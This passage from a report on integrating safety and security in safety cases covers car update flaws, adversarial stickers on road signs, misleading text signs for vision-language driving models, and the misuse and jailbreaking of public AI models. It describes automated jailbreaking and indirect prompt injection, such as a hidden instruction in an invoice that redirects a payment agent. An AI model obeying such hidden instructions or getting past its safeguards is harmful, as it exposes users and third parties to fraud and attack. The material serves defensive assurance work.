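2. The main computer sends its next request without any numbers, and the attacker inserts some of the ones removed earlier.
3. The main computer accepts the reply and passes it on, but only the computers whose numbers the attacker chose accept the new time.

If a carmaker had programmed each computer to check for a recent time before installing an update, some would install it and others would not, which could leave the car with incompatible software versions. Signing the request prevents this particular attack.

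The flaw was real, and the researchers found it before a carmaker could copy it from the sample. But the criterion came from an ordinary threat-modelling tool, so a security team working alone might have found the flaw too. The template added the link between an unsigned time request and the claim that the car remains safe after maintenance.

In *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of a later version of the Uptane design and used software to search it for attacks. They found the five vulnerabilities already known and six new ones that could stop a car from installing updates or make it install the wrong updates. The Uptane specification assumes that the source of time is secure, so the researchers also modelled an attacker who interferes with that source. A safety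 case that cited conformance with Uptane as evidence would have needed revision after these results, even if the carmaker had followed the specification exactly.

### A coffee cup and its hidden assumptions

The McMaster group later doubted that safety and security should have equal standing in one case. In *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities* (2023), Bandur, Lawford and colleagues start with a completed safety argument and search it for places where a malicious act would matter. They chose a fast-food coffee cup as their example to show that the method isn't limited to computers.

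The original case assumed that the cup contained no toxic material, so it could focus on burns. That assumption fails once an attacker is considered. The storage argument relied on printing instructions on the packages, checking the storage area weekly, and protecting cups from moisture, pressure and toxic substances. All three measures depend on people trying to do the right thing. Bandur and colleagues added claims that access to the storage area is restricted and monitored, that the people with access have been vetted, and that the packages are protected from tampering.

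They weren't satisfied with this version, because the separate safety and security claims repeated each other and made it harder to see how safety and security interact. They rewrote the claims as four joint ones. In the new version, at least two people check the packages each week for damage and tampering, and nobody can alter the record of the check afterwards.

Bandur and colleagues argue that protection against accidents is not enough. A lid may stop coffee from spilling when somebody knocks the cup over, but another person could damage the lid without the customer noticing. They acknowledge that their method is not a full security analysis, since it covers only malice that threatens safety. It also works best when the original case states its assumptions clearly, because a reviewer has less to find if the engineer never wrote down an assumption such as "nobody will tamper with the lid".

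### One argument that security can defeat

As with emergency braking, the best reason to keep a single safety argument is that the people at risk care about the outcome, not the cause. If a security team finds a way to change the pump's dose remotely, the finding should count against the same claim as a faulty motor would.

Zhao (2026) gives an example from automated driving in *此安全非彼安全*, a paper about the Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security. A developer claims to have a countermeasure for every hazard it has identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on updates and installs software that changes how the car interprets its sensor readings. This security failure defeats the developer's safety claim. Zhao argues that safety and security nevertheless need separate names, because a reviewer who thinks of everything as "safety" may ask about the hazard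 analysis and never about the signature check.

Engineers then have to decide how much a security finding should lower their confidence. Nigam and colleagues describe a method that scores a claim by the share of possible objections the developers have ruled out. In their example, the developers have ruled out 25 of 60, or about 42%. If a tester then discovers a way to take over the device, the score falls only to 25 of 61, or about 41%. The score is a poor guide when the new objection may make the whole claim false. In their discussion of airbags, they give a better rule, which is that an airbag's safety is unacceptable if the risk of an intruder setting it off is unacceptable.

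### Safety and security as problems of control

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method that Li and colleagues used on emergency braking. In 2013, she and William Young adapted it for security as STPA-Sec. They treat both accidents and successful attacks as a loss of control. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, work back to the commands that could lead to them, and only then look for causes such as faults or attacks.

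For the pump, a dangerous command would be to continue the infusion after the patient has received the full dose. The pump might do this because a flow sensor has failed, a nurse has entered the wrong weight, or somebody has falsified the sensor's reading. The analyst can find the problem without an attack rate or a catalogue of known attacks. A mechanical limit on the total dose could protect against all three causes. This is the method's main attraction, and it is particularly useful early on, when such design changes are easy to make.

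It is less useful for deciding how much to spend on a cause that is purely an attack, since the analyst still has to judge whether anyone is likely to try it. Johnson and Kelly report that an automotive case study by Schmittner, Ma and Puschner found significant limitations in STPA-Sec, which worked best during concept development and was not enough by itself for the rest of the project. A later variant, STPA-SafeSec, also examines attacks on individual components, but Chowdhury and colleagues object that it comes with no explanation of how to resolve conflicts between safety and security.

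### Separate teams with planned exchanges

Johnson and Kelly, at the University of York, want to keep safety and security work separate. Their Safety-Security Assurance Framework lets each team keep its own methods and pace, but requires them to exchange particular information at set points. Both teams follow the same basic principles. For example, they must preserve the purpose of a requirement when they break it into details, and the confidence they need depends on how much the software contributes to the risk. The teams also link their records. If the security team updates its entry on a weak maintenance password, the safety team has to review any hazard linked to it, such as an overdose.

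This arrangement suits the way companies are staffed, because security teams are often much smaller than safety teams and their members can't attend every meeting. Joint workshops take a lot of time and assume that everyone present is competent to contribute. Johnson and Kelly also warn that engineers who know little about the other field may not realise how little they know, and so trust their own conclusions too much. Keeping specialists in charge of their own analyses reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to recognise that the password and the overdose are connected. If nobody creates the link, the safety team won't learn of the change.

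Secrecy is another reason for separation. Safety engineers value openness, while security engineers may need to hide details. A thorough safety case can also show attackers where a system is weak. The framework therefore includes steps to restrict what the teams share. A company could let a reviewer with clearance examine the secret evidence and put only the conclusion in the safety case. Other readers would then have to trust that reviewer, as they do with the NRC's secret attack scenarios.

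The framework is compatible with a single safety argument, since Johnson and Kelly want the exchanges to produce an integrated case. Hawkins, Alexander and Kelly (2017) had already concluded in *From Safety Cases to Security Cases* that the differences between safety and security cases did not appear insurmountable. Specialists could sensibly do their own analyses, perhaps using system-theoretic analysis to find dangerous commands, while one person is responsible for the overall claim that the pump won't harm the patient. Separate teams are a problem mainly when nobody has that responsibility.

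### British guidance and 24 mistaken assumptions

Several British bodies have turned these ideas into guidance. In 2018 BSI, the national standards body, published PAS 11281, a code of practice on how security affects safety in connected vehicles and the systems around them. NPSA, the government's protective security authority, has a code for railways that covers physical and personnel security as well as computer security. Its subjects include company culture, design, operation and incidents.

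The codes gave engineers principles but not much help with writing the argument. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association for safety engineers, found little guidance on how to structure a combined case. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) sets out a structure based on Johnson and Kelly's framework. The group has also been working on principles for evaluating risk, where attack likelihood causes the most trouble.

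BSI's *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025) is more practical. It lists 24 mistaken assumptions, each on a card explaining why it matters, how to recognise it and what to do instead. Several describe errors from earlier cases. One is that "it is obvious when I have been attacked", which the Saudi plant's first shutdown disproved. Another is that multiple alarms will lead somebody to act, although operators at that plant cleared the daily alerts about the controllers' keys. A third is that engineers can assume a perfect security boundary, which is close to the IEC's assumed security environment.

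Some cards are warnings against simple remedies. A SIL 3 component is not always better than a SIL 2 one, because unnecessary protection can restrict the system's operation and add cost. BSI also advises making a system easier to observe, so that engineers notice dangerous states, but warns that the added test points could give attackers a way in. The cards are a good basis for a meeting between two teams that don't know each other's work. But they draw on their authors' experience, and a company could discuss all 24 without finding the flaw in its own product.

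### Do combined methods find more or cost less?

There is very little evidence comparing joint and separate teams. A useful test would give the same system to joint and separate teams of similar ability, then count the problems each group found and the hours it spent. None of the work on the Adelard, McMaster or York methods described here includes such a test. Bandur and colleagues left a comparison of their approach with a more traditional one to future work. In the doctoral thesis *Assuring Safety and Security*, Johnson (2020) partly evaluated the York framework through case studies and found that it had "some utility" in modelling the links between safety and security and identifying organisational gaps.

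The argument about cost is plausible but untested. Netkachova and Bloomfield write that companies don't want to "pay twice for assurance", or to discover late in a project that a security measure conflicts with a safety requirement. Nigam and colleagues give an example of a possible saving. A code that authenticates a message also detects accidental corruption, so a separate checksum may be unnecessary. But a company also has to count the cost of joint meetings, training and repeated reviews. Adelard's 2013 risk assessment method concentrates on events with large consequences and on differences from the existing system, which should limit the extra work.

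*Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors requirements analyses* (Dstl, 2025) describes a trial in which Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory hired a supplier to build and test a tool for joint analysis. The supplier adapted an existing open-source program and used it to write requirements for software that tracks deliveries by a military drone. In about a week of work, the supplier produced 57 requirements, of which 23 concerned safety and human factors and 8 concerned security.

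Dstl compared the results with a list of considerations it had drawn up beforehand. The results covered all of the considerations on organisation, 69% of those on equipment and none of those on military doctrine. Many requirements applied to the drone or the wider system instead of the tracking software, and some seemed to go unnoticed because several people were working in the tool at once. Dstl thought that better time management, more quality checks and more access to defence expertise would have improved coverage significantly. No separate safety and security teams attempted the same task, so the trial can't show whether they would have missed more or taken longer than a week.

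## Driverless-car perception and altered road signs

A car that reads road signs with a camera depends on signs that its manufacturer doesn't own and can't guard. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign may be able to make the car read it as a speed limit. The attacker doesn't break into a network, and the car's camera and computer work as designed. ISO 26262 fits this attack poorly because it covers only malfunctions. It is also unclear whether ISO/SAE 21434 applies, because ISO/SAE (2021) describes its subject as the cybersecurity of electronic systems "within road vehicles", and the sign is outside the vehicle.

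### How stickers change what a car reads

Sign-recognition systems increasingly use neural networks, programs that learn from many labelled photographs instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Given a new picture, the network calculates a score for each type of sign and reports the type with the highest score. Changing one pixel shifts the scores slightly, and someone with a copy of the network can work out which changes favour the wrong sign. Enough of these changes together make the network misread a stop sign that a person still recognises. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example.

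It is easier to alter an image file than a real sign, which a moving camera sees from changing distances and angles. The camera may miss faint changes, and a printer can't reproduce every colour. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed an algorithm to cope with this. It searches for the pattern that minimises

λ × (size of the change) + (unprintable colours) + (average failure to produce the chosen wrong label),

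where λ sets how strongly the algorithm favours small changes. The average covers many photographs of the sign, some of them artificially cropped or brightened, so that a single pattern works in varied conditions. The researchers first let the algorithm alter the whole sign to find where the network was most sensitive, then confined the changes to stickers in those places. They made the stickers look like graffiti, which most people ignore.

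### The first stop-sign experiments

Eykholt and colleagues built two networks to attack. One recognised 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy, and the other recognised German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, with 95.7% accuracy. The researchers photographed altered stop signs at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. They also filmed the signs with a smartphone while driving towards them at up to 20 mph, and tested every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the network classified the stop sign as the speed limit sign they had chosen.

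| Change to the stop sign | Network | Success when stationary | Success from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign, with subtle changes | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling written graffiti | American | 67% | – |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The American network classified the unaltered sign correctly in every frame of the drive-by test, and the German one was 99.4% accurate on the researchers' own stop-sign images, so the alterations very probably caused the errors. But the researchers had complete access to the networks, and they cropped each picture around the sign by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the black and white stickers produced the speed limit they intended only 70% of the time on the American network and 60% on the German one. The American network still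 misclassified the stop sign 90% of the time and the German one 100% of the time, which matters more for safety than which wrong sign they reported.

A car has to find a sign in the street scene before it can read it, and a program that does both is called a detector. Lu and colleagues replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the stickers did not work on detectors. Eykholt's team then reported that an improved version did. These results are compatible because Eykholt's team had not designed the first stickers for detectors. They also show why a safety case can't rely on a system's resistance to earlier attacks.

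### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025. They tried three published attacks on four recent car models from major brands. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they named five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Camry, without revealing which four they had tested.

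The researchers couldn't see the cars' software, so they designed stickers to fool two public networks and tested whether the stickers also stopped the cars from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. They drove at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, with three runs for each of 30 combinations of attack, public network, car and sign.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in every run and two succeeded in every run, both against stop-sign recognition on the same car. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for attacks carried over to other systems, mostly research networks. But the overall rate understates the risk to people who own the car that failed. One of the two successful attacks used Eykholt's method, which had carried over only 18.9% of the time in earlier research.

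Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory for signs is a major reason for the low rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work every time the car could recognise it, whereas a fake sign has to be recognised only once.

Suppose that a car has five chances to recognise a sign on the way past, and that an attack works half the time on each. If the chances are independent, the attacker succeeds with probability

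0.5⁵ ≈ 3% when hiding a real sign, and
1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97% when inventing a fake one.

Wang and colleagues used a version of this calculation to rescore the earlier attacks. The success rate of Eykholt's method at hiding a stop sign from a research network fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even when the attacker had full access to the network. For another published method, the rates without such access were 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for making a nonexistent one appear.

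The calculation is useful, but it only partly explains the results for the four cars. The one car without a memory for signs resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the one car that the stickers fooled did have a memory. Something else must have protected the first car, perhaps a network very different from the public ones. The calculation also multiplies probabilities as if each sighting were independent, as layer of protection analysis does with safeguards. A sticker that works from 20 metres away is probably more likely to work from 18, so it may hide a sign more often than calculated.

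A more important limitation is that the researchers tried only to hide signs from the commercial cars. If remembering signs makes the cars more vulnerable to fake ones, the 6.67% figure is no evidence that they would resist a fake stop sign on a fast road.

### Signs that give instructions

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which interpret pictures and text together. Their developers hope this broader understanding will help vehicles handle situations missing from their training data. The ability to read text also lets an attacker address written instructions to the vehicle in ordinary language, much as attackers hide instructions in text that AI agents read.

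In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) built a program that searches for effective wordings and uses an AI model to turn them into misleading signs. They tested the signs on a real robotic vehicle and on AI systems for driving, emergency drone landing and aerial object tracking. Like the first sticker experiments, these tests don't show how often a production car would obey such a sign.

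Better perception won't solve this problem, because the model reads the written instruction correctly and then follows it, whereas stickers on a stop sign make the network misread the sign. The car can't ignore all text either, since it has to obey signs that close a road or set up a diversion. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) calls the difficulty "trust boundary confusion". Its driving examples include a parking sign irrelevant to the journey and a malicious sign that leads the vehicle off a cliff. A human driver would probably reject the second sign, whoever put it up, because its instruction makes no sense.

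### Which standards cover an altered sign

Four documents are particularly relevant to a misread sign. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, while UL 4600 includes physical attacks. The opening statements of purpose in ISO/PAS 8800 and the University of York's main guidance on machine learning neither exclude cybersecurity threats nor include physical attacks.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers vehicles that are dangerous because their design isn't good enough, although nothing has broken. A camera system that can't cope with unusual images is a typical case, so the standard seems a natural place to deal with altered road signs. However, its scope excludes "cybersecurity threats" and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use". A table of causes assigns any "attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE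 21434, but keeps hazards from the vehicle's surroundings, including "passive infrastructure", in ISO 21448.

A road sign is passive infrastructure, so graffiti that happens to confuse a car is within the scope of ISO 21448. The same marks may be outside it if somebody designed them to cause a crash, just as the FAA's definition covers an accidental baggage fire but not arson. This distinction matters for testing because a pattern as effective as Eykholt's would hardly ever arise by chance, so engineers could photograph thousands of vandalised signs and find almost no errors.

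A safety team could reasonably read ISO 21448 as covering the engineered sign too, because nobody has broken into a computer and the exclusion of deliberate actions seems aimed at people who abuse a vehicle's features. But the team could equally read "cybersecurity threats" broadly and leave the sign to its security colleagues, who might think their job covers only the vehicle's electronics.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), is a specification that addresses "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in vehicle AI. A misread sign is an insufficient output whatever the cause, so this wording could cover attacks, though it doesn't mention them. ISO leaves hazard analysis to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific standards such as ISO/TS 5083. The introduction's table of related publications omits ISO/SAE 21434. If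 the earlier hazard analysis omitted altered signs, engineers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 may not notice the gap. They can still use it alongside ISO/SAE 21434, and *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), a paper on driving perception, cites both.

The American standards organisation UL takes the clearest position in UL 4600, which covers safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) requires a security plan and leaves out most other details of information security, but it puts "physical attacks (e.g., physical sensor damage)" in scope. The fuller scope text (UL, 2023) adds "accidental and malicious physical acts" and misleading sensor data. Stickers on a stop sign fit this description, although UL's example is damage to the sensor.

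UL also lets a company exclude certain conditions from its vehicle's intended operation, but the company must argue that the exclusion itself doesn't create an unacceptable risk. UL's example is a vehicle that isn't meant to drive in snow, whose maker must still show what happens if snow falls unexpectedly during a trip. Similarly, a company that excluded altered signs would have to explain what its car does when it encounters one. The car wouldn't have to handle every altered sign, but the company would have to argue that the risk is acceptable. The standard doesn't cover ordinary driving by a person who uses sign recognition as an aid.

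York's main guidance is *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It provides argument patterns and a process for "explicitly justifying the acceptable safety" of machine-learned components, and its summary does not mention attack. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a pedestrian braking component, describes the AMLAS process as producing 34 pieces of evidence.

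York has also published guidance by Adelard's engineers that addresses attack directly. Bloomfield and colleagues call the separate treatment of safety and security "no longer feasible". They added malicious acts to the possible causes in a conventional hazard study of a research vehicle, concentrating on the machine-learned parts. They assumed that attackers would be experts, since anyone can buy a car and practise on it. The study found credible threats to these parts if an attacker could change their inputs or outputs.

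Bloomfield and colleagues recommended checking that the camera feed is live and the image quality is good. These checks would catch a disconnected camera or a dirty lens, but a sign altered with stickers would pass both, because the picture is still live and sharp. Their warning about emergency stops is more relevant to signs. A car that stops whenever its confidence is low may stop in the middle of a junction, and an attacker could lower that confidence.

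### Why not just remove the sign?

A vandal can make a junction dangerous by removing a stop sign or covering it with a bin bag, which takes a few minutes and affects human drivers too. One view is that engineered stickers therefore add little to a risk that society already tolerates, and that carmakers should spend their money elsewhere. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) also notes that an attacker has to alter each sign individually and that people can see the changes. It proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead, which leaves the signs unaltered.

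One reply is that the attack scales. Designing the first pattern takes skill, but anyone can then print copies, and each copy may affect every car that uses the same software. This is similar to the Jeep hack, except that somebody still has to visit each junction. Covering signs with bin bags is just as easy to repeat, so scale alone doesn't defeat the sceptic's argument.

A better reply is that people may not notice an altered sign. Drivers can report a missing stop sign, but one with a few stickers still works for them and may stay up for months. It endangers only cars with the vulnerable software, and crash investigators might look for a fault in the car, as the specialists at the Saudi plant did with the safety controller.

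The sceptic is mostly right about hidden signs, because a driverless car needs some way to cope with missing signs anyway, such as a map that records where they should be, and this also helps when stickers hide one. The argument is much weaker for fake signs. If a thief put up a stolen stop sign on a motorway, other drivers would see it, but a printed pattern that only the car takes for a stop sign could cause sudden braking that drivers behind don't expect. Wang and colleagues' calculations suggest that making a fake sign appear is also easier than hiding a real one when the car remembers signs.

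### What a safety case would have to claim

A useful safety claim would be that an altered, missing or fake sign will not by itself cause the car to enter a junction unsafely or brake dangerously. Claiming that the car reads signs correctly is too strong, because no test can show this for every possible alteration, and it doesn't address what passengers care about, which is what the car does next. The safety case would also have to state which alterations it covers, such as stickers up to a certain size, and how capable an attacker it assumes. Adelard's level D, an expert with equipment to practise on, seems appropriate for an attacker who has bought the car.

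Tests on the complete car would be the most direct evidence, and they should include fake signs, normal driving speeds, rain and darkness. They also need many more runs than researchers can usually carry out. An attack that works 60% of the time will fail three times in a row about 6% of the time (0.4³), so three failures are weak evidence that a car is safe from it. Showing with 95% confidence that a particular attack works less than 1% of the time takes about 300 runs without a success. Because that result covers only the attack tested, the testers should have full access to the network and keep designing new patterns against the latest defences.

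A second source of information, such as a map, could support the claim better than a more accurate network. If the camera detects a speed limit sign where the map shows a stop sign, the car can slow down and check for traffic. This also works against patterns nobody has invented yet, as long as the attacker can't change the map too. But roadworks make maps out of date, so the engineers would have to decide when the car should follow a new sign instead of the map, and test that rule against fake signs.

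Several networks could also vote on what a sign means. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) finds that voting weighted by the danger of each mistake can improve reliability even under attack. A safety case would need evidence that the networks don't all make the same mistake, because an attack designed for one network often works on others. In Wang and colleagues' tests on research networks, stickers designed for one network fooled others in about 39% of frames.

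For a vision-language model, the safety case also needs to specify which written instructions the car may follow and what it will refuse to do regardless of what is written on a sign. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) develops reusable arguments for driving systems of this kind. One option is to let the model suggest a route while a separate program, which doesn't read text, rejects any path that leaves the road or hits an obstacle. This would prevent the car from obeying the sign that leads to a cliff, but not from following a false diversion along a drivable road. To detect the false diversion, the car would need to check with the highway authority or a remote operator.

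## Public AI models, whose users can be the attackers

Somebody who puts stickers on a stop sign is outside the car and has no right to give it orders. A public AI model, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, takes instructions from anyone who opens an account, and some of those people want help with a crime. The argument that a safety case for such a model cannot exclude attack runs as follows:

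1. An attacker can come in as an ordinary user.
2. The harm comes from the model doing what the user asked, not from a fault.
3. Attempts are cheap and numerous, and methods that work spread.
4. A more capable model draws more attackers.
5. So a safety case that covers only faults and honest mistakes leaves out a large source of harm, and cannot show that the model is acceptably safe.

The conclusion also depends on an unlisted premise, that the model's help makes serious harm more likely. A model that could only write poems might satisfy the first three premises without posing a serious risk.

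### Attackers the companies have caught

AI companies publish reports on the misuse they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten cases of social engineering, covert influence and hacking, including a likely scam from Cambodia and comment spam apparently from the Philippines. OpenAI's update, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), describes eight cases, mostly scams and influence operations.

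Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published larger numbers for hacking. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 Claude accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 were used to develop malware, and 54 were used to move between computers inside a hacked network. Anthropic banned more accounts than these, but the analysis covers only those with enough detail to classify.

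Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven kinds of harm, including fraud, surveillance, biological misuse and weapons development. In one case, a Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. It used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware if so. In another, extortionists broke into an energy company and claimed they could remotely control the current in customers' home car chargers.

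The companies caught these attackers and chose to write about them, and Anthropic calls its cases notable rather than typical, so the cases don't give a rate of attack. But they weaken one of the old reasons for excluding malicious actors. The NRC had no data on how often saboteurs would attack a reactor, whereas an AI company constantly receives attempts on its own computers and can count the ones it recognises. That count is a lower bound, because it omits anyone who succeeded unnoticed.

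### An attacker with an account

The intruders at the Saudi plant had to get through a firewall and a buffer network before they reached the safety controllers. Of the 832 Anthropic accounts, 80% misused Claude Code, a coding tool the company offers its customers, so they had no such barriers to get through. Guru and colleagues found no significant difference in risk between people who used that tool, the chatbot or the programming interface. An assumed security environment, like the one in the IEC's guidance, does not protect against attackers who are customers.

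Some attackers use other people's accounts. The extortionists in Anthropic's report stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking customers' identities would not have stopped them, since the key belonged to an honest customer.

A company can also restrict who uses its model. Anthropic has a verification programme for security professionals who need help with work that could equally serve an attacker. If a company offered a model only to a few vetted organisations, its safety case could rely partly on the vetting, but would then need evidence that those organisations protect their access keys. When a model is open to the public, it is hard to dispute that some users could be attackers.

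### Harm without a fault

A model that writes working malware on request has done what the user asked, so an engineer looking for a malfunction, as ISO 26262 requires, would find none.

One objection is that the safeguard is at fault when a model trained to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent complies with one. This is fair, and it lets a safety engineer treat refusal as a safety function that sometimes fails. But the failure rate depends heavily on who is asking, so a refusal rate measured on ordinary users' questions is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can get. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unintended outputs for this kind of reason.

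Often it isn't clear that the model should refuse, because defenders and criminals both search a company's systems for weaknesses. One attacker Anthropic describes claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker had also infiltrated and extorted. The attacker's requests to the model may have looked much the same for the honest reports as for the extortion.

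The premise is too strong, because some harm does come from failed safeguards. The argument still works with the weaker premise that serious harm *can* occur when every part works as designed.

### How long safeguards last against experts

The British government's AI Security Institute has a red team that attacks AI models to test how well their safeguards hold. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team trying to get instructions for a lethal mixture. The model refused, so the team used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it gave a list of materials and a recipe. The team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

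Automation matters because a safeguard that almost always works can still fail against somebody who keeps trying. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. After 10,000 attempts, the attacker has succeeded at least once with probability

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If the company closes each account after 100 attempts, each account has only about a 1% chance of success, and the attacker needs about 100 accounts on average. Monitoring and bans can therefore help as much as better refusals. The calculation treats attempts as independent, but in practice an attacker learns from each refusal, and repeating a request that the model reliably refuses gains nothing.

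Breaking the safeguards has become harder. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the time the institute's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safeguards, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The underlying study, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, found that of two models released six months apart, the later one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

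The effort needed to break a model also depends on the subject of the request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the institute's red team described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful requests. The speaker attributed the gap to companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of topics. A safety case that cites five hours of resistance should therefore specify which requests the testers tried. It should also explain what the figure implies for real attackers, most of whom are presumably less skilled than the institute's testers but may have months to try.

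Companies' models also differ greatly in how well they resist misuse. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured what it would cost to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. That is encouraging, but one test doesn't show that nobody can break those two models. An attacker who fails with one model can also try another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) had already reported that the company was increasingly finding attackers who used several.

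CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small downloadable models and that also worked on leading ones. This lets an attacker practise without any company watching. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once, while Jeep owners had to wait for a USB drive in the post. How much damage a published method does depends on how quickly the company notices it.

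Bypassing safeguards therefore takes little effort for some models and some topics, and more for the best-defended models. But several hours of expert work is still not much for someone planning a mass-casualty attack.

### More attackers, or more dangerous ones?

The evidence that capability draws attackers is weaker. In Guru and colleagues' data, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. But they selected the accounts, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The share could also rise without an increase in the number of attackers.

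Anthropic's own cases do not fit the premise well. The company found only one case of misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and that was illicit distillation, or training another model on their answers. In the other cases, attackers used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic says that safeguards on Mythos greatly limit what it will do for a hacker. Attackers may also have found the weaker models good enough, or escaped detection on the stronger ones. The report does not give enough information to tell these explanations apart.

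There is better evidence that capable models make each attacker more dangerous. One intruder in Anthropic's report went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic judges that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, but this is an expert opinion without a comparison group of similar criminals working without AI. In October 2025, OpenAI had described a more modest effect, with attackers mostly using AI to speed up what they already did.

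This is a problem for grading attackers by skill, as Adelard's engineers do for smart devices. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.28, between an account's technical sophistication and the rest of its risk score. The figure is rough, because Claude itself graded the sophistication from the account's prompts and use of tools. But if the model can supply the skill, a safety case cannot assume that unskilled attackers are harmless.

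The fourth premise should therefore be that a more capable model lets each attacker do more harm. The argument works just as well with this version, which also adds the missing condition that the model's help matters.

### Three attackers and three safety arguments

The attacker considered so far is a user of the model, so the company can observe their requests, refuse them, close the account and fix weaknesses afterwards. A safety argument about misuse by users can draw on all these safeguards, supported by red-team results and records of how quickly the company responds.

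Someone other than the user may also attack, by hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists this method, called indirect prompt injection, among the risks that set AI apart from other software. Suppose a school's office uses an agent that reads email and pays bills, and a fraudster sends it an invoice with hidden text giving a new bank account for the boiler firm. The school is an honest user, so banning it would punish the victim. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help much either, because updating a supplier's bank details is a normal task.

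The safety argument for the school's agent has to rest on limits to what it can do. The payment system could, for instance, hold any transfer to a new account until someone has telephoned the supplier. This works even against hidden instructions worded in ways nobody has thought of yet, although a clerk who approves forty transfers a day may stop making the calls. The AI Security Institute reports that tests it ran with the security firm Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. That is reason enough not to assume that an agent will ignore hidden instructions, although the figure isn't a failure rate. Anthropic reports that criminals use hidden instructions too.

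A safety case is hardest to make against an attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Someone who steals or downloads them can run the model on private computers and train it until it stops refusing. The company can't see the attacker's requests, close their account or fix their copy of the model. Against this attacker, evidence about monitoring and bans is irrelevant, and evidence about refusals adds little.

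For a model kept on the company's own servers, the safety case needs an argument that thieves will not get the weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a non-profit evaluator's comparison of companies' published policies, found that developers promise stronger protection for weights as a model approaches dangerous capabilities. If anyone may download the model, the only argument left is that it would not give attackers serious help even with its safeguards removed. That claim has to hold for years, because the company cannot recall the copies and other people will keep finding better ways to train them.

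### The case for leaving attack out

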